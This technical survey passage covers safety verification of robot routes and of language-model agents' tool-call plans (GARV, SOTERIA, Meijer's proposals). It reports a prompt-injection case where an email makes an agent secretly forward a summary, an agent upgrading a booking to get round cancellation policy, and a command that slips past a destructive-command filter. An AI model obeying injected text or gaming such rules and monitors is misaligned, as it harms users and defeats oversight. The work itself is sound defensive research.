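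For example, suppose the robot is at A and the plan is "go to L". There are two equally short routes, one through a hall H and one through a construction area C. The rule is never to enter C. The search starts at (A, ok, 1). One movement leads to (C, violated, 1), which the algorithm records. The other leads to (H, ok, 1) and then to (L, ok, 2), where the plan is complete.

GARV gives three main kinds of output:

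- A *certificate*, if the search finds no violation and at least one run completes the plan.
- A *counterexample*, which is a route that breaks the rule.
- A *safe refinement*, which is the cheapest route that completes the plan without breaking the rule. GARV returns this only if the navigation software can be made to follow a given route.

In the example, GARV returns the route through H if the software will follow it. Otherwise, it returns the movement from A to C as a counterexample. If no run breaks the rule but no run can complete the plan either, GARV reports the plan as infeasible instead of certifying it.

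For a map with |V| regions, a monitor with |Q| states and a plan of m actions, the product has at most |V| × |Q| × (m + 1) triples. With 100 regions, three monitor states and five actions, the limit is 1,800, regardless of how many routes the map contains.

Das and colleagues prove that GARV's answers are correct under certain assumptions. A certificate is valid if the contracts include every finite sequence of movements and events that the actions can produce, and the monitor recognises exactly the sequences that break the rule. If the contracts also exclude every sequence the actions cannot produce, GARV finds a counterexample whenever a violation is possible, and every counterexample is real. Otherwise, a counterexample may be a false alarm. A safe refinement guarantees the robot's safety only if the software follows it.

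The proof is by induction on the length of the route. Each movement in the contract corresponds to one step in the product, and the monitor reads the same event in both. The guarantee covers only rules that a robot can break within a finite time, such as "never enter C". It doesn't cover "the robot eventually arrives", because no finite part of a run can prove that the robot will never arrive.

### Tests of GARV

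Das and colleagues first compared the monitor's verdict on the listed commands with its verdict on the full route. They wrote 28 test cases by hand. In 12 of them, the route entered a construction area that the commands didn't mention, and the monitor accepted the commands but rejected the route every time. Among the 16 controls, it accepted the 14 safe plans both times and rejected the two that named the forbidden area. Because the researchers built the 12 hazards into the tests, the results confirm that expanding the commands into a route works but don't show how often such hazards occur in practice.

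They then tried 14 cases with plans from SPINE, which uses a language model to plan robot missions. RoboGuard, a guardrail program that derives safety rules from a map, checked the plans. It derived the right rule for all four maps, but in two cases it accepted a plan that would have taken the robot through the construction area. Those two plans contained only "go to the laboratory", followed in one case by "map the laboratory", and the only route to the laboratory crossed that area.

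In two other cases, SPINE named the construction area in its plan and RoboGuard blocked the plan. Five safe plans passed. There was no verdict in the remaining five cases, because SPINE described each inspection with an object and a question, while RoboGuard expected a single value. Das and colleagues ran each case once, on fixed maps and without a physical robot.

In these 42 cases, the navigation rule picked a single shortest route. Another 16 designed cases in simulation included contracts that allow several routes. In one, the robot selects a safe route, but an equally short one passes through a forbidden region, so a checker that examines only the selected route would wrongly certify the command. In another, every shortest route is safe, but allowing one extra movement admits an unsafe route, so a small change to the navigation settings could invalidate a certificate. GARV gave the expected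 answer in all 16 cases.

A test of the implementation compared GARV with a program that lists every route. It used 40 small maps, two kinds of rule and two limits on how far a route may exceed the shortest one, making 160 comparisons. The two programs agreed every time on whether all, some or none of the routes were safe, and on the length of the shortest safe route. No comparison involved more than 258 complete routes, so listing them was practical.

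For larger maps, they generated 30 graphs with 25, 49 or 100 regions and tested each with three limits on extra movements, for 90 evaluations. They always placed the forbidden region on the shortest route. GARV found a safe route in 72 evaluations and showed that none existed within the limit in the other 18. On the ten maps with 100 regions, allowing up to four extra movements raised the number with a safe route from six to ten. The median time to check all permitted routes rose from about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds.

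A much simpler method matched GARV's answers in all 90 evaluations of finding safe routes. It deletes the forbidden region from the map and looks for the shortest remaining route. GARV's advantage should lie in certifying whole sets of routes and in handling rules that depend on history. In one designed case, the robot may enter a region only after visiting a checkpoint, so deleting the region would rule out the correct route. The only other evidence on history-dependent rules comes from 80 of the 160 comparisons on small maps.

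The paper is inconsistent about how much of this testing was done. Several passages, including the conclusion, describe the checking of route sets and the search for safe routes as still to be evaluated. Yet the results section reports the 16 designed cases, the 160 comparisons and the 90 larger evaluations, which test these functions. Perhaps the older passages were written before the simulations were added and never revised.

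### Tubes for continuous motion

GARV treats movement between regions as a series of jumps, but a real vehicle passes through infinitely many positions. Checking its position at regular intervals can miss a collision. At 10.5 metres per second, a car travels 5.25 metres in half a second, so an obstacle shorter than that could lie entirely between two checks.

Some hierarchical methods define success only by the robot's state at sampling times. *Hierarchical decomposition of LTL synthesis problem for nonlinear control systems* (Meyer and Dimarogonas, 2017) divides a robot's task into three layers. The top layer chooses which regions to visit, and the middle layer finds a chain of neighbouring cells that avoids obstacles. The bottom layer designs a controller that must put the robot in the right cell at each sampling time. This condition alone does not prevent the robot from cutting across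 the corner of an obstacle between sampling times.

A *reachable tube* contains every state the system can be in during a time interval, so it is the counterpart of a path set for continuous motion. If an over-approximation of the tube does not overlap the unsafe region, the system is safe throughout the interval.

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) checks whether a vehicle can safely follow a plan made of straight segments between waypoints. For each segment, it computes a tube that bounds all the states the vehicle can pass through within a time limit, and checks it against the nearby obstacles. It then uses the part of the tube near the next waypoint, where the vehicle may switch segments, as the starting set for the next segment. The whole tube corresponds to PATH+, and the part near the waypoint to REACH+.

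Computing a separate tube for each of several hundred segments is slow. SceneChecker saves time by grouping segments that differ only by a shift or a rotation, since a car should behave the same way on a road that points north as on one that points east. The tool computes one tube for each group and checks it against the obstacles from all the segments in the group. If the tube overlaps any of them, the tool splits the group and tries again. In one test, DryVR, an existing tool, took 95 minutes to verify a car's plan of 520 segments. SceneChecker, using DryVR to compute the tubes, took 4.5 minutes and computed only seven tubes.

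SceneChecker returns "safe" or "unknown" and does not search for counterexamples. If its method can prove a plan safe without grouping, it will also do so with grouping. However, the tool relies on the user's claim that the vehicle behaves the same way after a shift or rotation, and if that claim is false, a "safe" result could be wrong. Sibai and colleagues verified this condition by hand for their own vehicles. All their test plans were safe, so the timings may not apply to unsafe plans, for which the tool has to split groups many times before returning "unknown".

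### When a neural network chooses the refinement

Tubes can also bound the states of a vehicle that chooses its refinements while driving. *Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies a car that turns left across oncoming traffic. One neural network, the behavior planner, decides whether to proceed, yield or stop. Each choice has its own motion planner, a neural network that sets the acceleration.

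At each step, the checker has a set of states the car might be in. It first bounds the behavior planner's output over that set to find every choice the planner might make. It then computes a tube for each choice over the next half-second and takes the union. Liu and colleagues prove that the car stays inside this union throughout the interval, whichever choice the planner makes.

In one test, the car started about 64 metres before the intersection, and an oncoming car would occupy the crossing between 14 and 16 seconds on the clock. The bound on the behavior planner was too loose to exclude any of the three choices, so the checker computed all three tubes. None overlapped the unsafe region, so the checker certified the planner. It also certified a version in which the car updated its estimate of the other vehicle's arrival, and a second planner that merged onto a highway in front of or behind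 a truck.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a single network to do the whole left turn. Its tube overlapped the unsafe region, which counts only as "uncertain". They then raised the number of simulated runs from a hundred to as many as a million and found real violations. They attribute this to ordinary neural networks responding to similar situations with similar accelerations. The car passes first from some starting positions and waits from others. From some positions in between, it does neither and enters the crossing at the wrong time.

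The certificates for the hierarchical planner cover narrow ranges of starting states. In the first test, the position varied by 30 centimetres and the speed by 0.01 metres per second. Letting the behavior planner update its decision more often would help the car adapt, but would also make the tubes larger and the check slower.

### How grid errors can hide unsafe states

Numerical error can undermine a safety check even if the model is right. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a standard method, works backwards from failure to compute the set of states from which even the best control cannot prevent a collision. The check is safe only if the computed set contains all of these states. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) shows that the usual way of computing the set can leave some out.

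The method assigns each state x a value V(x), which is positive if the vehicle can avoid failure forever. For a vehicle that moves in discrete steps, Tabbara and colleagues define it by

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of γV(f(x, u)) }.

Here l(x) is the current safety margin (such as the distance to an obstacle), u is a control (such as a steering angle), f(x, u) is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value is positive only if the vehicle is safe now and some control leads to a next state whose value is also positive.

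Standard programs compute the values at the centres of grid cells and ignore the variation within each cell. In two examples, a car avoiding an obstacle and an aircraft avoiding a pursuer, a grid with a resolution of 0.3 gave a smaller unsafe set than one with a resolution of 0.03. Some states that the coarse grid labelled safe are therefore probably unsafe. This is the same kind of error as omitting a reachable state from REACH+.

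The remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound for each whole cell. Suppose the safety margin is 0.2 at the centre of a cell, no point in the cell is more than 0.3 away from the centre, and the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A program that looks only at the centre finds a positive margin, but the margin elsewhere in the cell could be as low as −0.1. The lower bound for a cell s takes this into account:

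V_low(s) = min{ l_low(s), max over u of min over s′ of γV_low(s′) },

where l_low(s) is the lowest margin that the cell may contain and s′ ranges over every cell the vehicle might enter from s under control u. The control is the vehicle's own choice, so the formula takes the best one, but it assumes the worst about where in the cell the vehicle starts.

If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or negative, every state in the cell is unsafe, provided the vehicle has finitely many controls and the program has tried them all. The program splits the remaining cells into smaller ones. If it still can't classify a cell, it treats that cell as unsafe.

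Stopping the computation early can also leave the lower bound too high, because the program starts with values that are too high and lowers them in rounds. Tabbara and colleagues correct for this by subtracting γd / (1 − γ), where d is the largest drop in the last round. With γ = 0.9, the correction is nine times that drop.

A "safe" label means only that some sequence of controls avoids failure, so it protects the vehicle only if the controller follows one. The proof also applies only to motion in discrete steps. In the car example, the program simulates steps of 0.25 or 0.5 seconds at a speed of 1 unit per second and checks the car's position at the end of each. Between checks the car is never more than 0.25 units from a checked position, so enlarging the obstacle by 0.25 units on every side before running the program would extend the guarantee to the whole motion.

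## Verifying plans of tool calls made by language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling *tools*, which are functions for actions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result. If the model writes out its calls in advance, they form a plan, and a checker can bound the plan's results much as it would for a robot's plan.

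A tool call is a primitive action, and a sub-plan, such as "cancel a reservation", is a high-level action. A tool's *contract* consists of a precondition P on its inputs and a postcondition Q that relates its inputs to its outputs. If the inputs x satisfy P, the contract allows any result r for which Q(x, r) is true. The allowed results include every result the tool can return and possibly others, so a checker that has only contracts can prove a plan safe but in general cannot prove one unsafe.

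Preconditions need more care here than in the planning models, because a real tool may run even if its precondition is false. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of airline software that cancels a reservation whether or not the airline's policy allows it. If a checker treated the reachable set of such a call as empty, it would certify the plan without checking the states the call could produce. The checker must prove that the precondition holds or reject the plan.

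### Results that nobody has seen yet

The checker examines a plan before any of the tools has run, so the proof must hold for every result the contracts allow. Suppose the backup tool returns a value called ok, and its contract guarantees only that a verified copy exists if ok is true. As before, the checker cannot certify [Backup, Tidy], because the backup may fail. It can certify a plan with a branch, in which the agent runs Tidy if ok is true and stops otherwise, because that plan is safe whether or not the backup succeeds.

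AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article based on a talk by the programming-language researcher Erik Meijer, describes a plan that reads a source file and reports its length. The proof that this plan never deletes a file also has to cover every string the source file might contain. If the source file contains "now delete everything", only the reported length changes.

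### Why the certificate does not cover an improvising agent

This protection disappears if the model reads each result and then decides what to do next. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an agent that can fetch and send email. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, but one message contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address without telling the user, and the agent does so. This attack is called *prompt injection*. A certificate for the plan "fetch the emails, then summarise them" would still be a correct proof about that plan, but the agent carried out a different one.

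To certify an agent that chooses its tool calls freely, a checker would need a high-level action whose refinements include every possible sequence of calls. If one of the tools can delete the only copy of a file, the action's REACH+ contains that unsafe state, so the checker can't certify the agent. The software around the model therefore has to restrict it, either by executing only the plan the checker approved or by testing each call before it runs.

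Meijer proposes the first option, in which the model writes the whole workflow in a restricted format before any tool runs, a checker verifies it, and a separate interpreter executes it. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step, because the model has already written the workflow by the time a tool reads the email. However, the agent also can't respond to events that its plan doesn't cover, and Meijer notes that nobody has formally measured how this affects the agent's usefulness.

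### How SOTERIA represents a plan

SOTERIA combines both options. Before the agent starts, a language model translates the company's written policy and the tool descriptions into contracts and formal rules, which people then check. For each task, a language model writes a plan, partly from a library of already verified sub-plans. If the plan fails verification, the model receives a description of the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

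A plan in SOTERIA is a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure. Each edge contains at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a *guard*, a condition on the data collected so far. The agent may follow an edge only if its guard is true. The plan ends in an "accepting" state if the agent has completed the task, or in a "halting" state if it cannot safely continue. Loops are not allowed, so recursion is not a problem.

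He and colleagues illustrate this with a request to cancel a flight reservation. Under their simplified policy, the agent must first confirm that the customer has not flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model's first plan is as follows.

| State | What happens there | What the checker has established on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | the agent calls Get-Resv to fetch the reservation | the types of the inputs |
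| CHECK_AGE | the agent calls Hours-Diff to get the hours since booking, hrs | also the postcondition of Get-Resv |
| CHECK_RULES | if hrs ≤ 24 the plan goes to DO_CANCEL, otherwise it halts | also the postcondition of Hours-Diff |
| DO_CANCEL | the agent calls Cancel-Resv | also hrs ≤ 24 |
| DONE | the plan ends | also the postcondition of Cancel-Resv |

The last column is the *symbolic state*, written Σ(s), a formula that describes every combination of variable values possible at state s. For each edge from s to s′ with guard g, the checker computes

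δ(Σ(s) ∧ g),

where δ adds whatever the action on that edge establishes. For a tool call, this is the tool's postcondition. If several edges lead to s′, the checker joins their formulas with "or". This is the composition rule for REACH+, with formulas in place of lists of states.

However, Σ describes the plan's variables, not the airline's database. The checker can prove that the agent asked whether the customer had flown and received a particular answer, but whether that answer was true depends on the contract.

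### The three checks

SOTERIA turns each requirement into a logical statement and passes it to Dafny, an automatic program verifier.

The first check covers *tool contracts*. For every call to a tool with arguments x, Dafny must prove that Σ(s) ∧ g implies P(x), so that the agent never calls the tool with invalid arguments.

The second check covers *progress*. At each state before the end, Σ(s) must be satisfiable, since otherwise no run can reach that state and the plan contains a dead branch. Σ(s) must also imply that at least one outgoing guard is true, or the agent could get stuck. The cancellation plan passes because hrs is either at most 24 or more than 24. Because Σ is an over-approximation, checking satisfiability can expose a dead branch but cannot prove that a branch is live.

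The third check covers *policy compliance*. SOTERIA's rules concern sequences of calls, so the checker adds a record of the run to the symbolic state. This record exists only in the proof. It contains a step counter, a log of the relevant calls with their arguments and results, and a map showing which tool results contributed to each variable. The rule about flown flights becomes

∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true,

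where rid is the reservation number and ≺ means "happened before". In words, every cancellation must follow a check on the same reservation that confirmed no flights had been flown.

The plan above fails this check because, at DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no call to No-Flown. The rule is therefore false, and SOTERIA rejects the plan before any tool runs. Adding the missing call would not be enough, because No-Flown may return false. The repaired plan has to branch on the result and cancel only if it is true.

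The map can be used to check where data came from. For example, one rule requires a refund amount to depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation. The rule catches an amount that the model made up, but it would not catch an agent that looked up the fare and refunded twice as much, because the doubled amount still depends on the lookup.

Dafny tests the rules only at the end states. This was not enough for [Tidy, Backup], where a run could lose the file and then get stuck before reaching one. In SOTERIA, the progress check ensures that, under the model, every partial run can continue to an end state. The log also keeps every entry, so if a cancellation lacks an earlier check, the violation still shows in the log at the end. An unexpected stop is a problem only for rules that require a later action. For example, if the agent must read back every file it writes, a network failure between the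 write and the read breaks the rule, even though the plan passed.

### Calls inside a sub-plan

The request "cancel my reservation and refund me" combines two sub-plans. The parent plan treats each as a single tool call with a contract. For example, the cancellation contract guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or left unchanged if the policy forbids cancellation.

The appendix to *SOTERIA* explains how this affects policy checks. SOTERIA verifies each plan separately against its own rules. When it verifies a parent plan, it proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds and assumes its postcondition, without inspecting its internal states. The calls made inside a sub-plan therefore do not enter the parent's log, and the parent's proof can use only what the sub-plan's contract states about them.

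This is sound for a rule like the one about flown flights, because the sub-plan contains the cancellation, so its own proof must show that it also contains the check. But that proof cannot refer to calls made by the parent, so if the parent has already called No-Flown, the sub-plan must repeat the call unnecessarily.

Proving a sub-plan and its parent safe separately is not enough when a rule applies only if two calls occur in the same run. Under one of SOTERIA's airline rules, for example, an agent that looks up a reservation and later transfers the customer to a human must check the flown status before the transfer. Suppose a sub-plan for changing baggage looks up the reservation and halts, and the parent then transfers the customer. Each plan passes on its own, because the sub-plan makes no transfer and the parent's own log contains no lookup. The combined run still breaks the rule if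 neither plan checked the flown status before the transfer. To rule this out in advance, the sub-plan's contract would have to record the lookup.

### The runtime monitor

SOTERIA's SpecMonitor can catch this violation because it tests the calls the agent makes. Before each call, it adds the call, without a result, to the record of the run so far and evaluates the rules that the call could break. If any rule evaluates to false, it blocks the call and gives the agent the reason. After an approved call, it records the result and repeats any test that depended on the result, though a warning at that point may come too late. It checks rules about what must happen later only when the task is finished.

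Suppose the agent tries to cancel without checking the flown status. The monitor finds no earlier call to No-Flown, blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call. The agent makes that call, gets "true" and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows. The monitor needs no theorem prover because it checks one concrete run rather than every possible run.

In the standard "worklist" mode, the verified plan is only guidance. The agent receives a flowchart of the remaining steps but may make other tool calls if the monitor allows them, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer mentioned. The proof doesn't cover these extra calls, so only the monitor can block unsafe ones. The monitor is also a safeguard when the proof is incomplete. If no plan passes every check within the permitted attempts, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified plan and warns the agent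 about the unproven rules.

A strict mode blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point, including the harmless second lookup. It accepts only fully verified plans and does not use the SpecMonitor. Strict mode is meant for high-stakes work, but the baggage example would be more dangerous there, because verifying the plans separately misses the violation and no monitor checks the combined run.

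### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, all conversations with a simulated customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming jobs. For comparison, they ran each model without safeguards, with a second language model judging each call (NeMo Guardrails), and with two rule-based runtime monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts).

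A run succeeds if the agent completes the task without breaking any formal rules. The table gives SOTERIA's success rate, with the best rate among the four alternatives in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
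| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

SOTERIA had no rule violations in any of these runs, which He and colleagues report as 100% conformance. No alternative exceeded 93%.

Besides improving safety, the plans seem to have helped the agent carry out its tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected database change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With SOTERIA, the plan specified the change, and the agent made a change in every such task.

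The results on Toolathlon are less favourable. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 16.3%, if we ignore rule violations. With SOTERIA, they completed 18.6% and 9.3%. SOTERIA still had higher success rates because so many of the unguarded runs broke a rule.

Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed SOTERIA three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA's conformance was 100% in all five runs, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2%.

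On the conversational tasks, SOTERIA cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per task as the unguarded model, because it writes a new plan every time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents with SOTERIA and 32 cents without it. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA cost less than the unguarded model on them in all four cases.

### What verification and the monitor each contributed

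He and colleagues also added the parts of SOTERIA one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. A proof about a plan has little effect if the agent is free to leave the plan. GPT-5.4-mini still had 12 violations with sub-plans. Few of these can be due to failed proofs, because nearly all plans that used sub-plans passed verification with the same model and number of retries. Most probably came from detours.

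He and colleagues did not test the SpecMonitor without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much a verified plan adds to the monitor. The nearest substitute is AgentSpec, which enforced a translation of the same rules without a plan. It reached 50% and 36% success but let 8 and 14 violations through, so its monitor was also weaker.

Sub-plans had a clearer effect on planning. With them, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write a single plan. Its first attempt succeeded in 48.5% of turns, up from 23.3%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to repair than a procedure that breaks the policy. Part of the improvement may come from a weaker requirement, since the parent plan's proof doesn't have to consider the calls inside sub-plans.

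### How much 100% conformance means

The SpecMonitor enforces the same formal rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. If it blocks every call that would break a rule, the count must be zero. For most of the rules, 100% conformance therefore confirms that the monitor works as designed. Full conformance is better evidence for rules that the monitor cannot enforce by blocking, such as the requirement to read back a file after writing it. The completion rates are more independent because the benchmarks' own evaluators check whether the agent finished the task.

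An agent can also follow the formal rules and still violate the policy behind them. In one airline run without safeguards, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline rules printed in their appendix forbids it. The rules allow cabin changes, and they allow the agent to cancel a business-class reservation after looking it up and confirming that no flights have been flown. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked the flown status and then cancelled would score as fully conformant.

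Another example comes from Toolathlon, where the rule against destructive terminal commands checks for four strings, such as "rm -rf". The command "rm -r backups" deletes the whole "backups" folder but contains none of these strings. It also passes a separate rule about important file types because it includes none of them.

He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This probably improved the rules, but it also means they did not finalize them before the test. In a stronger test, people who had not seen the formal rules would judge the runs against the written policy.

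### Other checkers that work before execution

VeriPlan (Lee and colleagues, 2025) translates a user's constraints into temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, and uses a model checker to test a language model's plan against them. Its plans are single sequences of steps without branches, and it doesn't monitor their execution, as He and colleagues point out. It would therefore suit a daily schedule better than a task in which the next step depends on a tool's output. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that model checking improved plan quality and user satisfaction in a study with 12 users.

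*Agentproof* (2026) checks the structure of workflow graphs that developers have built with existing agent software. It can find an exit that no run can reach, even on a rarely used branch that tests would probably miss. It leaves violations that depend on content or context to run-time guardrails.

Meijer's method can also track data through a workflow. To prevent the email leak, the checker looks for a path from the result of fetching email to the body of a message addressed outside the company. If it finds one, the workflow does not run. In a later talk, *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer proposes using automatic logic solvers to check plans against business rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) records that Nada Amin and other contributors have built an open-source verifier, Guardians, from his earlier proposal.

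Meijer also gives an example of how a specification can be too weak. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the model writes a workflow that deletes every text file, because this takes one call instead of two. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the workflow satisfies it. Meijer's solution is to add a *frame condition*, which requires all other files to stay unchanged.

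He writes this condition into the deletion tool's contract, but this alone does not make the workflow fail. A stronger contract shrinks REACH+, so any workflow that passed before still passes. The task specification also needs a frame condition requiring every file except foo.txt and bar.txt to survive. With that added, the workflow that deletes all text files fails. The condition on the tool is still necessary, because without it the checker could not prove that two separate deletions leave the other files alone.

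### Errors in translating rules

All these checkers need formal rules, but people usually write them in ordinary language. A language model can translate them, but the translation may be syntactically valid and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and concluded that this translation is the bottleneck for verifying agents.

Dantas and colleagues take their main figure from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the standard language for such problems. The benchmark tests whether each translation is equivalent to a correct one. Without examples or extra training, GPT-4o translated 24.8% of the problems correctly, although 94.4% of its outputs were valid and looked plausible. Dantas and colleagues report 34.2% for the best model with extra training, and these two percentages are the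 ends of their range.

They rate the certainty of this evidence as "very low", the bottom grade on a four-level scale borrowed from medicine, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They lowered the grade because of limitations in the study, the narrow range of tasks and the reliance on a single benchmark. *Planetarium* covers three simple domains, such as stacking blocks. The reported range is for models from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The translations also describe a starting situation and a goal, whereas SOTERIA's rules describe permitted sequences of calls, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many of its rules would be wrong without human review.

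Even so, a mistake in the starting situation alone can make a certificate wrong. Suppose the user writes "tidy up my files, I'll make a backup later", and the translation records that a backup exists. The checker then starts from {O, B} instead of {O}. Every later step of its proof is correct, but it certifies Tidy, which can delete the only version of the file.

Measuring such errors is difficult. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could use an equivalence test of this kind in only three domains and had to compare the structure of the translations in three others. Dantas and colleagues describe two ways to reduce errors. The translator can ask the user about ambiguous requirements or break a complicated requirement into simpler parts. Neither guarantees a correct translation. Instead, He and colleagues had people go through each policy clause by clause.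 This took a few hours for each benchmark's 24 to 41 rules and still missed errors that the researchers later found while auditing the results.

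## How unmodelled side effects invalidate a certificate

A certificate is a proof about a model, and the model can be inaccurate even if the rules and the starting state are right. A tool may have side effects that aren't in its description, such as deleting, changing or sending something. The agent can then lose a file even though the checker's reasoning is correct.

### When a proof about the model holds in the world

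Let α(w) be the model state that describes a real situation w. In the backup example, α(w) records whether the original and a copy exist, and leaves out everything else, such as file permissions. A certificate holds in the world under three conditions:

- The real starting situation w₀ fits the state s from which the checker started, so α(w₀) = s.
- Every real step has a matching step in the model. If the situation can change from w to w′ at some point in the run, the model allows a change from α(w) to α(w′) at that point.
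- Every situation that is really unsafe corresponds to a state in the unsafe set U.

The proof is by induction. The real run and the model agree at the start. If they have agreed so far, the next real step has a match in the model, so they still agree after it. Every situation in the real run therefore corresponds to a state in the plan's path set. The certificate shows that no such state is in U, so by the third condition none of the real situations is unsafe.

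The second condition is the *transfer condition*. It only has to hold in situations that can arise while the agent carries out the plan, but it covers every change in those situations, including changes the agent didn't cause.

An "unsafe" verdict needs a match in the other direction. The checker bases it on a run in the model, so the model's steps must be possible in reality, from every situation that the model state describes. The standard planning model of a robot that stacks blocks fails this test. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, it lets the robot pick up any block with nothing on top of it, although other objects may obstruct every path of the arm. A REACH− computed from this model may contain states that the robot cannot reach.

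The two kinds of bound therefore fail for different reasons:

| Error in the model | Example | REACH+ | REACH− |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a real result | Deleting the original sometimes removes the copy too, but the model leaves this out | invalid | still valid |
| It includes an impossible result | The model lets Tidy remove the copy, which never happens | still valid | invalid |
| It has a wrong result in place of the real one | The model has Backup making a copy, but the tool makes none | invalid | invalid |

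*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of the third kind of error. The paper studies tools that language models use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting the two. According to its description, one trading tool gets the user's explicit approval before it submits an order, but its code submits the order immediately. A checker that relied on the description would conclude that the user had approved every order. Its REACH+ would omit the state that the tool actually produces, and its REACH− would contain a state that the tool cannot produce.

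### A backup folder that mirrors deletions

Suppose the cloud refinement of Backup puts the copy in a folder that a sync program keeps identical to the user's documents folder. When a file disappears from the documents folder, the program deletes it from the backup folder too. The designer doesn't know this and still describes the deletion in Tidy as deleting O and leaving B alone.

| Step | State in the model | Real state |
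|---|---|---|
| Start | {O} | {O} |
| Copy to the cloud | {O, B} | {O, B} |
| Delete the original | {B} | { } |

The user has lost both files, although the checker certified [Backup, Tidy]. Its proof assumed that a completed Backup leaves a copy, which is true here, and that Tidy never removes one, which is false. In the model, Tidy can lead from {O, B} only to {B} or back to {O, B}, but the real step led to { }.

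More checking within the same model would not have found the error. Replacing Tidy with its primitive actions gives the same verdict, because the error is in the description of a primitive action. The local test, path sets and monitors all rely on such descriptions being correct, as do the systems for tool calls and robots. He and colleagues assume in SOTERIA that tool contracts describe the tools accurately, and the theorem that Das and colleagues prove for GARV does not cover behaviour that the map or the contracts omit.

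Timing can make the loss harder to notice. If the sync program runs once an hour, the copy still exists when the plan ends, so checking the folder then would confirm the model's prediction, but the copy disappears later. The certificate is true up to the end of the plan, but the user wanted the file to last longer. To cover this case, the model has to include changes that the plan causes but that happen after it ends.

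### Four kinds of omission

**Missing effects on facts in the model.** By default, gzip compresses a file and deletes the original. A designer might reasonably assume that it only adds a compressed file. Suppose an agent wants to know how much space compression would save, so it compresses the file, notes the size and deletes the compressed version. If we count the compressed version as a copy, the model predicts the states {O}, {O, B} and {O}, but the real states are {O}, {B} and { }.

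A side effect can change facts that the model lacks. One tool in the study by Shi and colleagues is supposed to convert a local PDF file into text, but its code also uploads the file to an outside service. Another saves generated code to a file and also changes the file's permissions. A model with only O and B cannot represent either change, because its state is the same before and after. A certificate that the file survives would still be true. But if the file is confidential, the upload leads to a situation that the user considers unsafe but the model represents as safe, so the third condition fails.

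**Other actors and stale information.** On many Linux systems, a background service called systemd-tmpfiles deletes files that have been in the temporary folder for about ten days without use. If an agent puts a backup there and runs Tidy two weeks later, a checker that starts from the recorded state {O, B} starts from the wrong state. For changes during the plan, the checker can extend the composition rule. Let ENV(S) contain every state that others can bring about from a state in S, including the states of S themselves. Then

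Sᵢ⁺ = ENV(the union of REACH+(s′, hᵢ) over all s′ in Sᵢ₋₁⁺).

If others may delete the copy at any time, the set after Backup is {{O}, {O, B}}, and the set after Tidy contains { }. The checker can certify the plan only if something prevents others from deleting the copy until the plan ends.

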